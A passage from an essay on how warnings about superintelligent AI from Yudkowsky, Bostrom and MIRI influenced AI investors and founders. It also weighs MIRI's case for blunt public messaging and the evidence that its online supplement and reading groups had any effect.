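A more serious charge is that warnings about powerful AI persuaded people to build it. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, wrote that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at most valuable work.) By Konstantinou's account, Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, first took superintelligence seriously after hearing Yudkowsky speak. In 2010 Yudkowsky introduced Legg and another co-founder, Demis Hassabis, to the investor Peter Thiel at a party at Thiel's house. Thiel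 invested $2.25 million and became DeepMind's first major investor. Google later bought the company for at least $400 million.

The review in Transformer calls the warnings "intoxicating" and notes that OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman was an avid reader of Yudkowsky. In *How Peter Thiel’s Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution*, Hagey (2025) writes that Yudkowsky also played a large part in Thiel's early AI investments.

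Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), an academic book on the danger of AI, was widely read in the technology industry. Brundage writes in *Taking Superintelligence Seriously* that Bill Gates and Elon Musk recommended it, but that mischaracterisations of its ideas were common. Sam Altman did not misrepresent them. In his 2015 blog post *Machine intelligence, part 1*, he called the book the best thing he had seen on the subject and correctly explained that AI could be dangerous without malice, just as people kill bacteria by washing their hands without bearing them any ill will.

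That explains indifference better than several reviewers of the later books did. Altman and Musk had understood the danger, but they chose their own remedy and announced OpenAI the same year. Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) quotes and criticises an interview in which Musk said they wanted AI to be widespread, and that having many AIs was probably better than having a few. Altman hoped to make it freely available.

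It is hard to say how much difference the warnings made. Altman's remark was a jibe, and DeepMind might have found another investor. The 2025 book can't have led to the founding of companies that were already spending hundreds of billions of dollars, although Marcus worried that it would accidentally hype their products.

If the story is true, it counts against private persuasion at least as much as against books for the public. Legg heard a talk, Thiel met the founders at a party, and Altman read a demanding book with care. These kinds of communication rank high in the fidelity model. They apparently conveyed the argument well, and some of the people they reached still went on to build what they had been warned about, so better fidelity wouldn't have prevented that.

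### Whether a blunt claim helps milder ones

MIRI answers the worry about sympathy by arguing that a blunt claim opens a discussion in which milder claims can be considered. In 2024 it wrote that it wanted to "shatter" the Overton window, the range of respectable opinions, rather than shift it. It gave three reasons for being blunt. First, plenty of other organisations already make the diplomatic case, often while agreeing with MIRI in private. Second, audiences notice political manoeuvring and are tired of it. Third, demands as large as MIRI's must be backed by the full message. MIRI accepted that some people would stop inviting it to things. It also argued that even unpopular measures help by being part of the debate.

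Some reactions to the book fit this. Yglesias, and Shlegeris in *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, recommended it without sharing MIRI's certainty.

Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* gives another reason to avoid hedging. It argues that protests with carefully qualified demands, such as asking chief executives to pause if everybody else does, attract a limited number of people, while anger at AI companies is widespread. But much of that anger is about jobs and cyberattacks, so a campaign that drew on it could gain supporters who had never heard the argument about superintelligence. The size of the campaign would not show whether that argument had been restated faithfully.

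Experts on protest don't settle the matter either. In Apollo Surveys' *Social Change and Protests* (2023), 69% of the academics surveyed thought disruptive tactics were effective for causes, like climate change, that already have high public awareness and support. A halt to AI may lack that awareness and support, and publishing a startling book is much less disruptive than blocking a road.

The difficulty with the reply is that a blunt claim can also become the only thing people discuss. Bensinger pointed out that MacAskill seemed to agree with MIRI on most of what it cares about, including that AI companies are irresponsible and that governments should get involved. Shlegeris agreed that these weaker claims matter most for decisions. But he said the book centred on a much stronger claim, so it was reasonable for MacAskill to focus his review on it.

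Konstantinou, writing from outside the field, encountered the same problem. He could imagine people who fear for their jobs joining forces with people who fear extinction. But after considering what near-certain doom might justify, including war with a nuclear state and total surveillance, he concluded that such a coalition would eventually have to decide whether it believed the argument. People may listen to a milder claim because of the book, but the book's opponents can also come to oppose that claim.

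### What MIRI did for readers

MIRI's 2024 plans included a short book for general audiences and an online reference for "the nuance and complexity" that the book would have to leave out. The finished online supplement answers objections at far greater length than the 233-page book could.

People have used the supplement to correct reviewers. Harms quoted it against Collier on the cost of limiting chips, and on whether one AI or several would emerge. After Transformer raised its objection about monkeys, a commenter linked to the supplement's page about why humans still have horses. In both cases, a supporter had to find the right page after the review was already out.

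The reading groups that MIRI offered to support could also help, since one member may remember a condition that another forgot. But if nobody noticed the limit on page 7, the group could just as easily agree on the wrong version, unless a question drew attention to it. Groups also attract people who were already keen, so a good result wouldn't show that the discussion helped.

MIRI has published no evidence that the supplement or the groups made restatements more accurate. In 2024 it asked supporters to report what happened when people came across its material. At the time of its 2025 fundraiser, it still needed to hire someone to measure which messages and arguments worked. When a commenter on the fundraiser asked how MIRI knew which of its projects had succeeded, an employee said the book "feels like a slam dunk" but gave no measurement.
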